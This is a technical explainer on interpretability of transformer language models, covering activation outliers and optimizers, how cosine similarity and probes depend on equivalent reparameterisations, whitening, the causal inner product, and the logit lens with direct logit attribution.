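
In a space with many dimensions, the coordinates of a random direction look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. A sum of features that point in random directions has the same property. A kurtosis well above 3 therefore suggests preferred axes. For example, if 999 coordinates follow a standard normal distribution and another equals 20, the kurtosis is about 83. A kurtosis of 3 does not prove that the axes are arbitrary, because features aligned with the axes could also produce it if their strengths were normally distributed.

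The trained model's residual stream had a kurtosis far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the recorded activations. Because kurtosis depends on the choice of axes, it is suitable for detecting whether the published axes are special.

To find the cause, Elhage's team replaced LayerNorm with a norm layer that treats all directions equally, but the outliers remained. They also considered limited numerical precision, since storing large and small features in separate coordinates might reduce rounding errors. However, rotating the trained model barely affected its test loss, so its computation did not need the original axes.

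Precision could still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. In one, every layer used the same rotation, so all layers computed on one set of axes while the residual stream stored its vectors on another. In the other, every read and write had its own rotation. Both models trained about as well as the original and had a residual-stream kurtosis close to 3.

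The difference appeared when the team converted the vectors to the axes on which the MLPs read them. The outliers were about as strong as in the original model with a shared rotation, but with independent rotations they were small and occurred mainly in early layers. So outliers form on the axes of the layers' weights, mainly when many layers share those axes.

The remaining suspect was Adam. Plain gradient descent (SGD) moves all the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient, $m$, and squared gradient, $v$, and changes the weight by

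$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. Suppose the first gradient for two weights is $(3,1)$. Ignoring $\epsilon$ and the learning rate, and using bias-corrected averages, Adam moves both weights equally, in the direction $(-1,-1)$. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes $(1.41,2.83)$, and Adam again moves both coordinates equally. On the original axes, however, that step is $(-1.41,0)$, so the second weight does not move at all. SGD takes the same step whichever axes we use.

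Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively. They had ruled out other causes but had not trained a model without Adam, and they allowed that an unidentified mechanism might be responsible.

### Tests with other optimizers

Caples and Neuhaus ran that comparison on a transformer with 12 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. They report that excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so that a normal distribution scores zero, rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near zero with SGD and momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps, but both models reached the same loss, so the difference in kurtosis was not simply a result of one model having learned less.

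Kaul, Ma and colleagues' *From Attention to Activation* (2024) found the same pattern in GPT-2 models. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70 with RMSProp and about 3 with SGD. Like Adam, RMSProp scales updates weight by weight. The SGD model had the worst prediction error, so this comparison alone is less convincing. The paper also introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients before computing Adam's averages and then rotates the resulting update back. OrthoAdam and a change to the attention softmax together reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1 without making the model worse. The softmax change alone had not removed the outliers.

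Adam is not a sufficient explanation, though. He, Noci and colleagues (2024) varied both the optimizer and the architecture in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*. They defined kurtosis differently, using each coordinate's root mean square over many inputs, so their kurtosis equals 1 when all coordinates are equally large. Their alternative optimizer, SOAP, applies Adam on rotated axes that it learns during training. The table gives results for 125-million-parameter models trained with the same learning rate and $\epsilon$.

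| Architecture | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm before each layer | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 |
| LayerNorm before each layer | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 |
| Standard norm layers removed | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 |
| Standard norm layers removed | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 |

The architecture without standard norm layers has other changes that keep training stable. At 7 billion parameters, it kept kurtosis below 10 with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, while the standard architecture exceeded 600. Norm layers therefore contribute to high kurtosis, even though a norm layer without learned gains treats every direction alike.

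An identity from the same paper helps explain how both causes could matter. If we scale the activation matrix $X$ so that its average squared entry is 1, then

$$n^2d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X)+\sum_{i\ne j}(X^\top X)_{ij}^2=\sum_{a,b}(XX^\top)_{ab}^2.$$

The right side sums the squared dot products between all pairs of token vectors, including each vector with itself. It is large when the vectors for different tokens are similar, and rotation does not change it. The left side splits the same total into two terms, one for large individual coordinates and one for relations between different coordinates. Rotation changes how the total is divided between them. In the two-coordinate example, the 45-degree rotation lowers He's kurtosis from 2 to 1 and moves the difference into the second term.

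In a model with 1.2 billion parameters, the layer with the strongest outliers also had the most similar token vectors. He and colleagues note that similar vectors don't guarantee outliers, because relations between coordinates could account for the total instead. *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) reports that Adam tends to concentrate this total in individual coordinates, while SOAP spreads it over several. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the main second-order contribution to the growth of kurtosis is no larger for SOAP than for an optimizer that scales each weight separately.

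### What native coordinates are evidence of

Outliers' alignment with single coordinates is mainly evidence of how the model was trained. Models trained on rotated axes perform as well without this alignment, and rotating a finished model removes it without changing the function the model computes. Kaul and colleagues suggest that the outlier coordinates do not correspond to any meaningful feature of the input, because the same ones are large for every text. But a direction that is large for every text could still affect the output. Testing this requires removing the direction, in whichever coordinates the model uses, and measuring the effect.

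*S2D* (2026), which describes a way to suppress outliers, argues that the dominant singular directions of a model's weights carry meaning, but that their extreme sizes are mostly artifacts of optimization. The rotation experiments it cites support a narrower conclusion, because rotation spreads a large direction over many coordinates but leaves the singular values of the weight matrices unchanged. Evidence that an optimizer produces smaller singular values without hurting performance is more relevant to the claim about size.

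The native axes also affect training. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that GPT-2 trained 16% more slowly with Adam after a random rotation of its entire parameter space. Elhage's team found no such slowdown, but they rotated only the residual stream, whereas the full rotation also mixes weights from different parts of the network. The optimizer can therefore benefit from other aspects of how the weights are arranged even when the choice of residual axes makes no difference to the model.

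Other structure in the residual stream is more closely tied to the function the model computes. Guda removed the direction of the predicted token's unembedding vector from the activations and grouped the remaining directions by how much they vary between prompts. Guda then scrambled one group at a time while the model generated text. Scrambling the group with the most variance changed the output after 1.17 tokens on average, while scrambling a random group of 12 directions changed it after 22.86. High variance alone may explain much of this difference, so the experiment does not establish that the predicted token's direction is special. But these groups rotate with the residual stream, so their effects do not depend on which coordinates a weight file uses.

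The permitted coordinate changes determine how strong a claim about native coordinates can be. The table compares signed permutations with the general rotations that folding allows for an RMSNorm model.

| Claim about a model | After a signed permutation | After a rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Residual coordinate 17 carries a feature | number or sign may change | feature generally spreads |
| Some single residual coordinate carries it | still true | generally false |
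| Some single MLP neuron carries it | still true | still true |
| Adding a certain vector changes behavior | true of the converted vector | true of the converted vector |
| Parallel analysis selects 39 components | same, up to random shuffling | may change |
| 90% of the variance lies in 39 components | same | same |
| A few residual coordinates are outliers | still true | usually false |

Rotated models also occur outside experiments. QuaRot, for example, rotates models to remove outliers, because a few very large values make it hard to store the others with few bits. The absence of outlier coordinates in such a model is not evidence of which optimizer trained it.

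## Measuring angles and fitting probes

Rotating the residual stream changes the coordinates of its vectors but not the angles between them, so researchers often describe activations by their angles. They usually measure these with cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Some parts of a transformer also allow other transformations that leave the model's output unchanged but can change angles, so the measured similarity there depends on which equivalent form of the model a researcher uses. Fitting the same kind of probe to two equivalent forms can also give different answers.

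### How stretching changes an angle

The vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$ are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Stretching the first axis threefold turns them into $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$. Their dot product is $9-1=8$ and both have length $\sqrt{10}$, so the cosine is 0.8.

For any invertible map $D$ and vectors $u$ and $v$, the new cosine is

$$\cos(Du,Dv)=\frac{u^\top Gv}{\sqrt{u^\top Gu}\,\sqrt{v^\top Gv}},\qquad G=D^\top D.$$

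If $D$ is orthogonal, $G$ is the identity and every cosine stays the same. Cosines also stay the same if $D$ is an orthogonal matrix times a nonzero constant, because the constant cancels. Any other map changes some angles. Unless two vectors lie on one line, a suitable map can give them any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

The map's condition number $\kappa$, its largest stretch divided by its smallest, limits how much an angle can change. After the map is applied, two perpendicular vectors can have a cosine of at most $(\kappa^2-1)/(\kappa^2+1)$. For $\kappa=3$ this maximum is 0.8, so the example above is the worst case.

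### Where a transformer allows stretching

Because of the norm layers, the residual stream can't be stretched unequally in different directions without changing the model's function. In an RMSNorm model, the known function-preserving changes only rotate, reflect or uniformly scale all residual stream vectors together, so they don't change the cosines between them.

LayerNorm models are an exception because LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates. The residual vectors $(5,2,2)$ and $(2,5,2)$ have a cosine of 0.73. Centering the weights that write to the residual stream changes these vectors to $(2,-1,-1)$ and $(-1,2,-1)$, which have a cosine of −0.5. The centered value is better to report because the model doesn't use the mean.

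The output of a norm layer feeds only into linear maps, so each coordinate can be rescaled without changing what the model computes, as long as the weights of those maps are rescaled to compensate. Suppose the final norm has gains 3 and 1, and two tokens have the unembedding vectors $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$. Folding the gains into the unembedding changes these vectors to $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$, which raises their cosine from 0 to 0.8. The activations that the unembedding receives are no longer multiplied by the gains, so the angles between them change too.

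An ordinary RMSNorm checkpoint can have any set of angles at the input to the unembedding. If we rotate the residual stream of a folded model by $Q$, set the final gains to $\Gamma$ and replace the unembedding $U$ with $UQ^\top\Gamma^{-1}$, the logits stay the same. But the unembedding is now applied to $\Gamma Q\hat x$ instead of the normalised final vector $\hat x$, which gives $G=Q^\top\Gamma^2Q$. Every symmetric matrix with positive eigenvalues has this form. Folding sets $\Gamma$ back to the identity, so all folded forms agree on the angles. This makes the angles reproducible, but not more meaningful than others.

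Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that no fixed inner product on an attention head's queries or keys is invariant across equivalent forms of a model. RoPE does not solve the problem, because each pair of coordinates still has its own free scale. The paper gives the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by deleting stored keys according to their cosine similarities. KeyDiff could delete different tokens in two equivalent forms of a model, even though their outputs are identical when no keys are deleted.

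| Vectors | Available changes | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Residual vectors, RMSNorm | orthogonal maps and one common scale | invariant |
| Residual vectors, LayerNorm | also changes to the mean coordinate | invariant after centering |
| Norm-layer outputs | stretching through the gains | convention-dependent |
| Unembedding vectors | stretching, and one vector added for all tokens | convention-dependent |
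| Queries, keys and values | stretching inside the head | convention-dependent |
| ReLU or SwiGLU activations | one scale per neuron | convention-dependent |
| GELU activations | reordering | invariant |

A researcher's own preprocessing can also change angles. The vectors $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.98 because both have a large first coordinate. If the dataset mean is $(10,0)$, subtracting it leaves $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, which have a cosine of −1. Kawin Ethayarajh's 2019 study of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 drew attention to this problem in language models. In Cain's summary of the study, a few dominant directions strongly influence cosine similarity. Subtracting the mean removes a shared offset, but the result depends on which texts are used to compute the mean.

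Standardizing, or dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, makes even residual-stream angles depend on the axes. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have mean zero and standard deviations of 3 and 1. The vectors $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ have a cosine of 0.8, but standardizing turns them into $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which have a cosine of 0. Rotating the model by 45 degrees first gives both coordinates a standard deviation of $\sqrt5$, so standardizing shrinks them equally and the cosine stays at 0.8.

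### From recommender systems to neural networks

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, raised the problem for matrix factorization, a technique that recommender systems use to predict which items a user will choose. It learns a vector for each user and each item, and uses their dot products as predictions. If training penalises only the size of the predictions, one can multiply any coordinate of the user vectors by a constant and divide the same coordinate of the item vectors by that constant. This changes the cosines between items without changing the predictions.

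Steck and colleagues found a rescaling that makes every item perpendicular to every other in the extreme case where the model has as many coordinates as items. They also trained a model with 50 coordinates on simulated data for 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Three reasonable rescalings of that model gave very different patterns of similarity between items.

Penalising the user and item vectors separately, much as weight decay does in neural networks, removes this freedom. The vectors can still be rotated, but rotation doesn't change the cosines, so they are unique. The researchers acknowledge that it is an open question whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

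Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replied that the training objective is at fault, and that keeping every item vector at length 1 during training removes the freedom to stretch coordinates arbitrarily. Normalising the vectors after training does not remove it, because the stretch has already changed their directions. This is mostly right, but the proof overlooks some arrangements of vectors. If every item vector is $(0.71,0.71)$ or $(0.71,-0.71)$, multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 gives $(0.87,0.5)$ and $(0.87,-0.5)$. Both still have length 1, but their cosine rises from 0 to 0.5. The constraint works when the items' squared coordinates vary enough, as they normally would with many items.

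Cain tested the effect in two small neural networks by inserting an invertible map after a hidden layer and its inverse into the final classifier. One was a two-layer network that classified handwritten digits, and the other was a convolutional network with 68.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. All predictions stayed the same, and the logits changed only by rounding error.

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
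|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change in cosine | 0.133 | 0.050 |
| Jaccard overlap of the 10 nearest neighbours | 0.721 | 0.723 |

On Digits, a Jaccard overlap of 0.72 means that about 8.4 of the 10 nearest neighbours stayed the same, because the measure divides the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in at least one list. Roughly 16% of each list was therefore new, rather than the roughly 28% that Cain inferred from the overlap. The effect grew with the condition number $\kappa$. At $\kappa=20$ on CIFAR-10, the mean change in cosine was 0.08 and 37% of images had a different nearest neighbour. The largest possible change for perpendicular vectors at that $\kappa$ is 0.995, so typical pairs moved far less than they could have.

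These experiments alter one layer that feeds directly into a linear classifier. The closest equivalent in a transformer is the input to the unembedding. The residual stream between layers is a poorer match because norm layers prevent such maps there. Cain also chose the maps, so the numbers don't indicate how much angles differ between separately published models.

### Whitening the activations

If the model doesn't determine the angles, a researcher can choose an inner product by some other principle. One option is whitening, which Cain recommends as a canonical form. It multiplies activations by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, so that they vary equally in every direction. The inner product of $u$ and $v$ becomes $u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v$. If someone rewrites the activations with an invertible map $D$, the covariance becomes $D\Sigma D^\top$, and

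$$(Du)^\top(D\Sigma D^\top)^{-1}(Dv)=u^\top\Sigma^{-1}v.$$

Whitened cosines are therefore the same in every equivalent form, as long as everyone uses the same texts to estimate $\Sigma$. But according to *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), any further rotation of the whitened coordinates gives an equally valid whitening, so whitening can't determine which coordinate carries a feature.

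Whitening assumes that one standard deviation matters equally in every direction. In Cain's digit classifier, the covariance eigenvalues ranged from 0.015 to 36.6, so whitening scaled up the lowest-variance direction about 49-fold relative to the highest-variance one. If the lowest-variance direction contains mostly noise, many of the cosines will also be mostly noise.

Some properties of whitened data are also true by construction. *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (2026) lists three that hold exactly if the covariance is computed from the same vectors being whitened: their mean is zero, their covariance is the identity, and their mean squared length equals the number of coordinates. Small samples also distort the spread of lengths. For 5,000 random normal vectors with 768 coordinates, the standard deviation of length is 0.649 after whitening, compared with 0.707 in theory. Equal variance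 in all directions is therefore a result of whitening rather than a discovery about the model, and other findings should be compared with random data that went through the same steps.

### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, choose an inner product based on what the model's output words mean. They start from the fact that training on output probabilities cannot select one inner product over another, because softmax gives the same probabilities if an invertible map changes all unembedding vectors and a compensating map changes the final activations.

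A causal inner product makes the directions of any two causally separable concepts perpendicular. Each concept has two values, such as male and female, and the unembedding vector of "queen" minus that of "king" gives one estimate of the gender direction. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary freely without changing the other. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" illustrate, but the choice between English and French is not separable from the choice between English and Russian.

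Finding it directly would require directions for a great many concepts, so Park and colleagues add an assumption. If we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, knowing its value for one concept should say nothing about its value for a separable one. Under this assumption, the covariance of the unembedding vectors $\gamma$ constrains the inner product, and the simplest solution is

$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,v.$$

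This is whitening again, but with the covariance of the vocabulary instead of the activations. The conditions allow other solutions because they leave one free number per coordinate, or 4,096 in LLaMA-2 7B, the model Park and colleagues studied. Park and colleagues set all of these numbers to 1 because they had no principle for choosing them.

A concept normally has one direction among the unembedding vectors, used to measure it, and another among the activations, used to change it. The transformation defined by a causal inner product makes the two directions coincide, so researchers can construct a steering vector from pairs of words alone. In a follow-up, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park's team estimated vectors for over 900 concepts in Gemma and LLaMA-3 and reported that hierarchies of concepts also produce right angles. For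 example, the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal".

The formula gives the same values in every equivalent form of the model, for the same reason that whitening by activations does. The disagreement is about what a right angle means when measured with this formula.

### Right angles that appear by default

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq et al., 2025) repeated the follow-up's analysis in cases that should not give the same result. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Five categories of unrelated objects, such as toasters and penguins, showed the same geometry as animals, and so did real categories in a model with random, untrained unembedding vectors.

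One explanation they offer is that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular even without whitening, with cosines of typical size $1/\sqrt d$ for $d$ coordinates, or about 0.02 for 2,048. The other is that whitening pushes the vocabulary vectors further apart, and can make all of them exactly perpendicular if there are no more tokens than coordinates.

In that case the right angles of a hierarchy follow from averaging. Take six tokens with perpendicular vectors of length 1, put the first three in an invented category, and make the first token a subcategory. The category's average vector is $(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13,0,0,0)$ and the subcategory's is $(1,0,0,0,0,0)$. Their difference is $(\tfrac23,-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,0,0,0)$, whose dot product with the category vector is

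$$\tfrac29-\tfrac19-\tfrac19=0.$$

The same cancellation occurs for any nested categories, meaningful or not. The cancellation is only approximate in real models, because their vocabularies have many more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions. Even so, near-perpendicularity alone is weak evidence that a model has learned a hierarchy.

*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) did not find the predicted right angles when it applied the follow-up's method to whitened activations for mathematical concepts in two Qwen models. The cosine between a parent concept's vector and the difference between child and parent was −0.67 to −0.68, where the theory requires 0. With an unrelated concept in place of the parent, it was −0.70. If the parent and child vectors were perpendicular and equally long, it would be −0.71, so parent and child were almost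 as unrelated as random concepts. This is compatible with the objection by Golechha and colleagues, because the automatic cancellation depends on the child's examples being part of the parent's average and may disappear when each concept has its own texts.

Some practical evidence supports the causal inner product. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder trained on whitened unembedding vectors found coherent features, while one trained on the original vectors did not. But whitening may only make the dictionary easier to fit, in which case the result would not show that the model uses the angles whitening produces.

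Researchers still use the causal inner product to test whether concepts are separate. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) applies it to directions for different languages and interprets values near zero as separation and larger values as association. Given the results for random categories, the larger values are more informative.

The ordinary inner product on the published weights may not be arbitrary either. According to *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, gradient descent can favour solutions in which independent concepts are almost perpendicular, even though the training objective does not require it. Like outlier coordinates, these near-right angles would be evidence about training, and they could disappear in an equivalent form of the model.

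### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe and a steering vector are both lists of $d$ numbers, but they change differently under an invertible map $A$ of the activations. A steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, while a probe $w$ becomes $A^{-\top}w$, which keeps its scores the same.

Suppose a steering vector and a probe both equal $(1,1)$, and we stretch the first axis threefold. The steering vector becomes $(3,1)$ and the probe becomes $(\tfrac13,1)$. Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine falls from 1 to 0.6. A rotation would change both vectors in the same way, so their cosine would stay at 1. Comparing a probe with a steering vector by cosine is therefore safe in the residual stream, but not inside an attention head or after a norm layer with gains.

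The same caution applies to different uses of one vector. Yao and colleagues note that research on refusal used a single estimated direction in two ways, adding it to activations and removing their component along it. Adding the converted vector has the same effect under any invertible map. Removing a component requires a dot product, so it has the same effect only under rotations and uniform scaling.

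### Why polynomial probes are stable

How much freedom a probe has to cope with depends on how different two equivalent models can be. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, answer this for the final readout. Suppose two models give identical logits $Uh=U_*h_*$ for every input, their final vectors $h$ and $h_*$ have the same number of coordinates, the vectors $h$ span the whole space, and both unembeddings have full rank. Then exactly one invertible matrix $A$ satisfies

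$$h_*=A^{-\top}h,\qquad U_*=UA^\top.$$

This follows from choosing $d$ tokens whose unembedding vectors are linearly independent. Their logits give $d$ equations, which determine $h_*$ as a fixed linear function of $h$. If the models share only their probabilities, subtracting one token's equation from the others removes the common shift in the logits and gives the same relation. If the readout has biases, the final vectors can also shift by a constant, so the general relation is an affine map, meaning an invertible linear map followed by a shift. If the logits are only approximately equal, the relation is also approximate, and its error grows as the smallest singular value of the unembedding shrinks.

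Lee and Kondor argue that a type of probe should be able to express the same scores before and after any affine map. Otherwise a property could seem readable in one form of a model and unreadable in another. To keep probes simple, they also require the possible scores to form a finite-dimensional linear space, which means every score is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions. They prove that the only nonzero spaces of continuous functions that meet both requirements are the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree 1 gives linear probes with a bias, and degree 2 adds squares and products of pairs of coordinates.

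Two examples make the result plausible. A space that contains $x^2$ must also contain $(x+1)^2$ and their difference, $2x+1$, so it always includes polynomials of lower degree. A space that contains $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ must contain $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-t)$ for every $t$, and no finite set of functions spans all of these.

Some probes that the theorem excludes are still stable. Neural networks with a fixed number of hidden neurons, for example, can also absorb any affine map into their first layer. They fail the theorem's other requirement because the sum of two such networks may need twice as many neurons.

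Probes can need degree-2 terms. In an artificial task where the label depends on whether two hidden binary values match, linear probes had a balanced accuracy of 0.501, which is chance, and degree-2 probes had 1.000. Lee and Kondor also tested probes for subject-verb number agreement, using the scores of simpler probes on Pythia-410m as inputs. A linear combination of these scores had an AUROC of 0.755, and a full degree-2 polynomial had 0.872. A restricted polynomial with a single product of two linear scores did best, at 0.955, probably because it overfitted less.

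### Fitting choices that break stability

Even if a type of probe can express the same scores in every form, the fitting procedure may not find them. A sparsity penalty is the clearest case. The polynomial $x_1^2$ has one term, but after a 45-degree rotation it becomes

$$\tfrac12x_1^2-x_1x_2+\tfrac12x_2^2,$$

which has three. A probe limited to a few terms may no longer be able to express it.

Lee and Kondor measured this with a degree-2 target in 64 coordinates. They fitted one probe with all terms up to degree 2 and another with the 50 terms that correlated best with the target, then applied random affine maps. Converting the full probe to the new coordinates reproduced its scores to within $1.14\times10^{-11}$. The sparse probe, restricted to its original 50 terms, had an $R^2$ of −18.3, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The sparse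 probe's function can still be written in the new coordinates, but it takes more terms than the restriction allows.

In another test, Lee and Kondor used the product of two hidden numbers as the target and transferred each probe between four equivalent sets of coordinates.

| Probe | $R^2$ where fitted | $R^2$ after transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| All terms up to degree 2 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
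| Sum of a few products of linear scores | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Polynomial kernel | 1.000 | below 0 |
| Degree 2 with a sparsity penalty | 0.915 | below 0 |

Products of linear scores transfer because an affine map turns each linear score into another linear score, so the number of products stays the same. The kernel probe compares activations through their dot products, which the maps change. But it also computes a degree-2 polynomial, so writing out that polynomial first would have allowed an exact transfer.

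Weight decay (an L2 penalty) adds the squared length of the probe's weights to the loss. Rotations preserve that length for a linear probe, but other maps don't. Suppose two coordinates always have the same value $s$ in the training data, and the probe has to predict $s$. With a very small penalty, the fitted weights are $(0.5,0.5)$. If we stretch the first coordinate threefold and refit, the weights are $(0.3,0.1)$, which correspond to $(0.9,0.1)$ in the original coordinates. Both probes are perfect on the training data, but on a new activation $(1,-1)$, the first gives 0 and the second gives 0.8.

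For degree-2 probes, even a rotation can change the penalty. In the example above, the squared coefficients of $x_1^2$ add up to 1 before the rotation and 1.5 after it. Halving the squared coefficient of each cross term brings the total back to 1.

Standardizing each coordinate before fitting keeps gains and other rescalings of single coordinates from changing the result, but makes the result depend on rotations. If the activations are whitened before an L2 penalty is applied, neither rescalings nor rotations affect a linear probe. The penalty then equals $w^\top\Sigma w$, the variance of the probe's scores, which no invertible linear map of the activations changes. However, whitening also makes it easier for the probe to rely on directions with little variance.

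| Linear probe | Rotation | Rescaling single coordinates | Any invertible map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between class means, as a steering vector | stable | stable | stable |
| No penalty, with a unique best fit | stable | stable | stable |
| L2 penalty | stable | changes | changes |
| Standardizing, then L2 penalty | changes | stable | changes |
| Sparsity penalty | changes | changes | changes |
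| Whitening, then L2 penalty | stable | stable | stable |

A sparsity penalty stays the same under signed permutations, which reorder the residual coordinates or flip their signs, but rotating the residual stream generally changes it.

In practice the effect on accuracy can be small. Lee and Kondor refitted several probes on Pythia-70m after each of 20 random affine maps, keeping the probes' usual penalties. The standard deviation of the AUROC across maps was 0.0008 for linear probes, 0.0011 for a single product of linear scores and 0.0040 for full degree-2 polynomials. It was 0.188 for a small neural network of similar size, which reflects unreliable training more than any limit on what the network can express. But stable accuracy doesn't guarantee stable weights, as the two probes that predicted $s$ perfectly show.

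Lee and Kondor prove the affine relation only for the final readout, and they expect earlier layers to allow different transformations. In the residual stream, requiring stability under every affine map would rule out usable probes. For example, a linear probe could take the squared length of the residual vector as an extra input. A rotation leaves that input unchanged, but stretching an axis turns it into a different polynomial.

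## Reading intermediate layers as token predictions

A language model's final norm layer and unembedding turn the last residual vector into token scores. Researchers can apply the same readout to earlier layers to see when an answer appears, or to single components to see which ones promote it, without the labelled examples and fitting that a probe needs. The resulting numbers depend on how researchers handle means, scales and biases. Some of these choices only rewrite the model in an equivalent form, while others change what the researcher measures.

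### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final norm layer and the unembedding to the residual vector $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$. For a LayerNorm model,

$$z_\ell=U\left[\gamma\odot\frac{h_\ell-\mu(h_\ell)}{\sigma(h_\ell)}+\beta\right],$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the final norm layer's gain and bias, and each row $u_t$ of $U$ is one token's unembedding vector. After the last layer, the formula gives the model's actual logits.

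In the earlier three-coordinate model, a token's embedding is $(2,1,0)$ and a neuron adds $(3,1,2)$. Suppose the gains $(1,2,4)$ and biases $(0,1,0)$ now belong to the final norm layer, and some vocabulary token has the unembedding vector $(3,1,0)$. The norm layer turns the final residual vector $(5,2,2)$ into $(1.41,-0.41,-2.83)$, so the token's logit is 3.83. If we apply the lens before the neuron, when the residual vector is still $(2,1,0)$, the token's logit is 4.67.

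The logit lens produces the same probabilities in every equivalent form of the model discussed so far. Rotating the residual stream rotates $h_\ell$ and the unembedding together, and folding only moves $\gamma$ and $\beta$ into the unembedding. But these probabilities can still mislead, because later layers may use an intermediate vector quite differently from how the unembedding does.

Using a norm layer other than the final one breaks the invariance. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, applies "the corresponding" norm layer to residual vectors from inside the network. If that means the norm layer at the same depth, the reading depends on how the model file stores that layer's gain. Doubling one coordinate of the gain and halving the weights that read it would leave the model's output unchanged, but would double that coordinate in the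 vector the lens passes to the unembedding. The final gain doesn't cause this problem because any compensating change is made in the unembedding, which the lens also uses.

The formula also assumes that norm layers act on copies of the residual stream. In post-norm models such as BERT, they act on the stream itself after each addition. An intermediate vector in such a model has not yet gone through the later norm layers, so applying only the last one does not put it in the form the output layer was trained on, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains in a study of a chess-playing network.

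### Splitting a logit into contributions

Direct logit attribution divides one logit among the components that wrote to the residual stream. The final vector is a sum $h=\sum_j c_j$, where the $c_j$ are the embedding and the outputs of the heads, MLPs and layer biases. Subtracting the mean is linear, so the logit of token $t$ is

$$z_t=\sum_j\frac{u_t^\top\big(\gamma\odot(c_j-\mu(c_j))\big)}{\sigma(h)}+u_t^\top\beta.$$

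Each term of the sum is one component's direct contribution. In the example, the embedding contributes 2.12, the neuron 0.71 and the norm bias 1, which add up to 3.83. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) uses the RMSNorm version of this formula to separate the contributions of attention and MLPs at each layer.

A component's direct contribution leaves out everything later layers do with its output. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) points out that a later head can amplify or cancel what an earlier head wrote. A later MLP can also turn that output into evidence for an answer that the unembedding could not have read from the original output.

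Some work, such as *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026), simplifies the formula by leaving out the norm layer. This shortcut gives the right ranking at one position if the software has folded the gain and removed the means, but can reverse it otherwise. With the example's published weights, the dot products with $(3,1,0)$ are 7 for the embedding and 10 for the neuron, so the neuron appears to contribute more. After folding the gain and centering the writing weights, the unembedding vector is $(3,2,0)$, the embedding writes $(1,0,-1)$, and the neuron writes $(1,-1,0)$. The dot products are then 3 and 1, which is the same ratio as 2.12 to 0.71.

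Other norm layers can also sit between a component and the residual stream. In OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, a norm layer rescales the attention layer's output before the model adds it to the stream. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that skipping this norm made per-head contributions overshoot what the layer wrote by about a factor of three. Skipping it is a calculation error, not a choice of convention, and comparing the sum of the heads' contributions with the recorded output can catch it. The comparison must reject sums that are too large as well as too small, because a test that only requires the sum to reach, say, 90% of the output would accept 300%.

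### What centering the unembedding changes

Let $\bar u$ be the average of all unembedding vectors and $x$ the output of the final norm layer. Centering replaces each $u_t$ with $u_t-\bar u$, so

$$(u_t-\bar u)^\top x=z_t-\bar u^\top x.$$

The shared shift $\bar u^\top x$ does not change probabilities, token order or differences between logits. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) notes that this shift is the average logit. Centered logits therefore always average zero.

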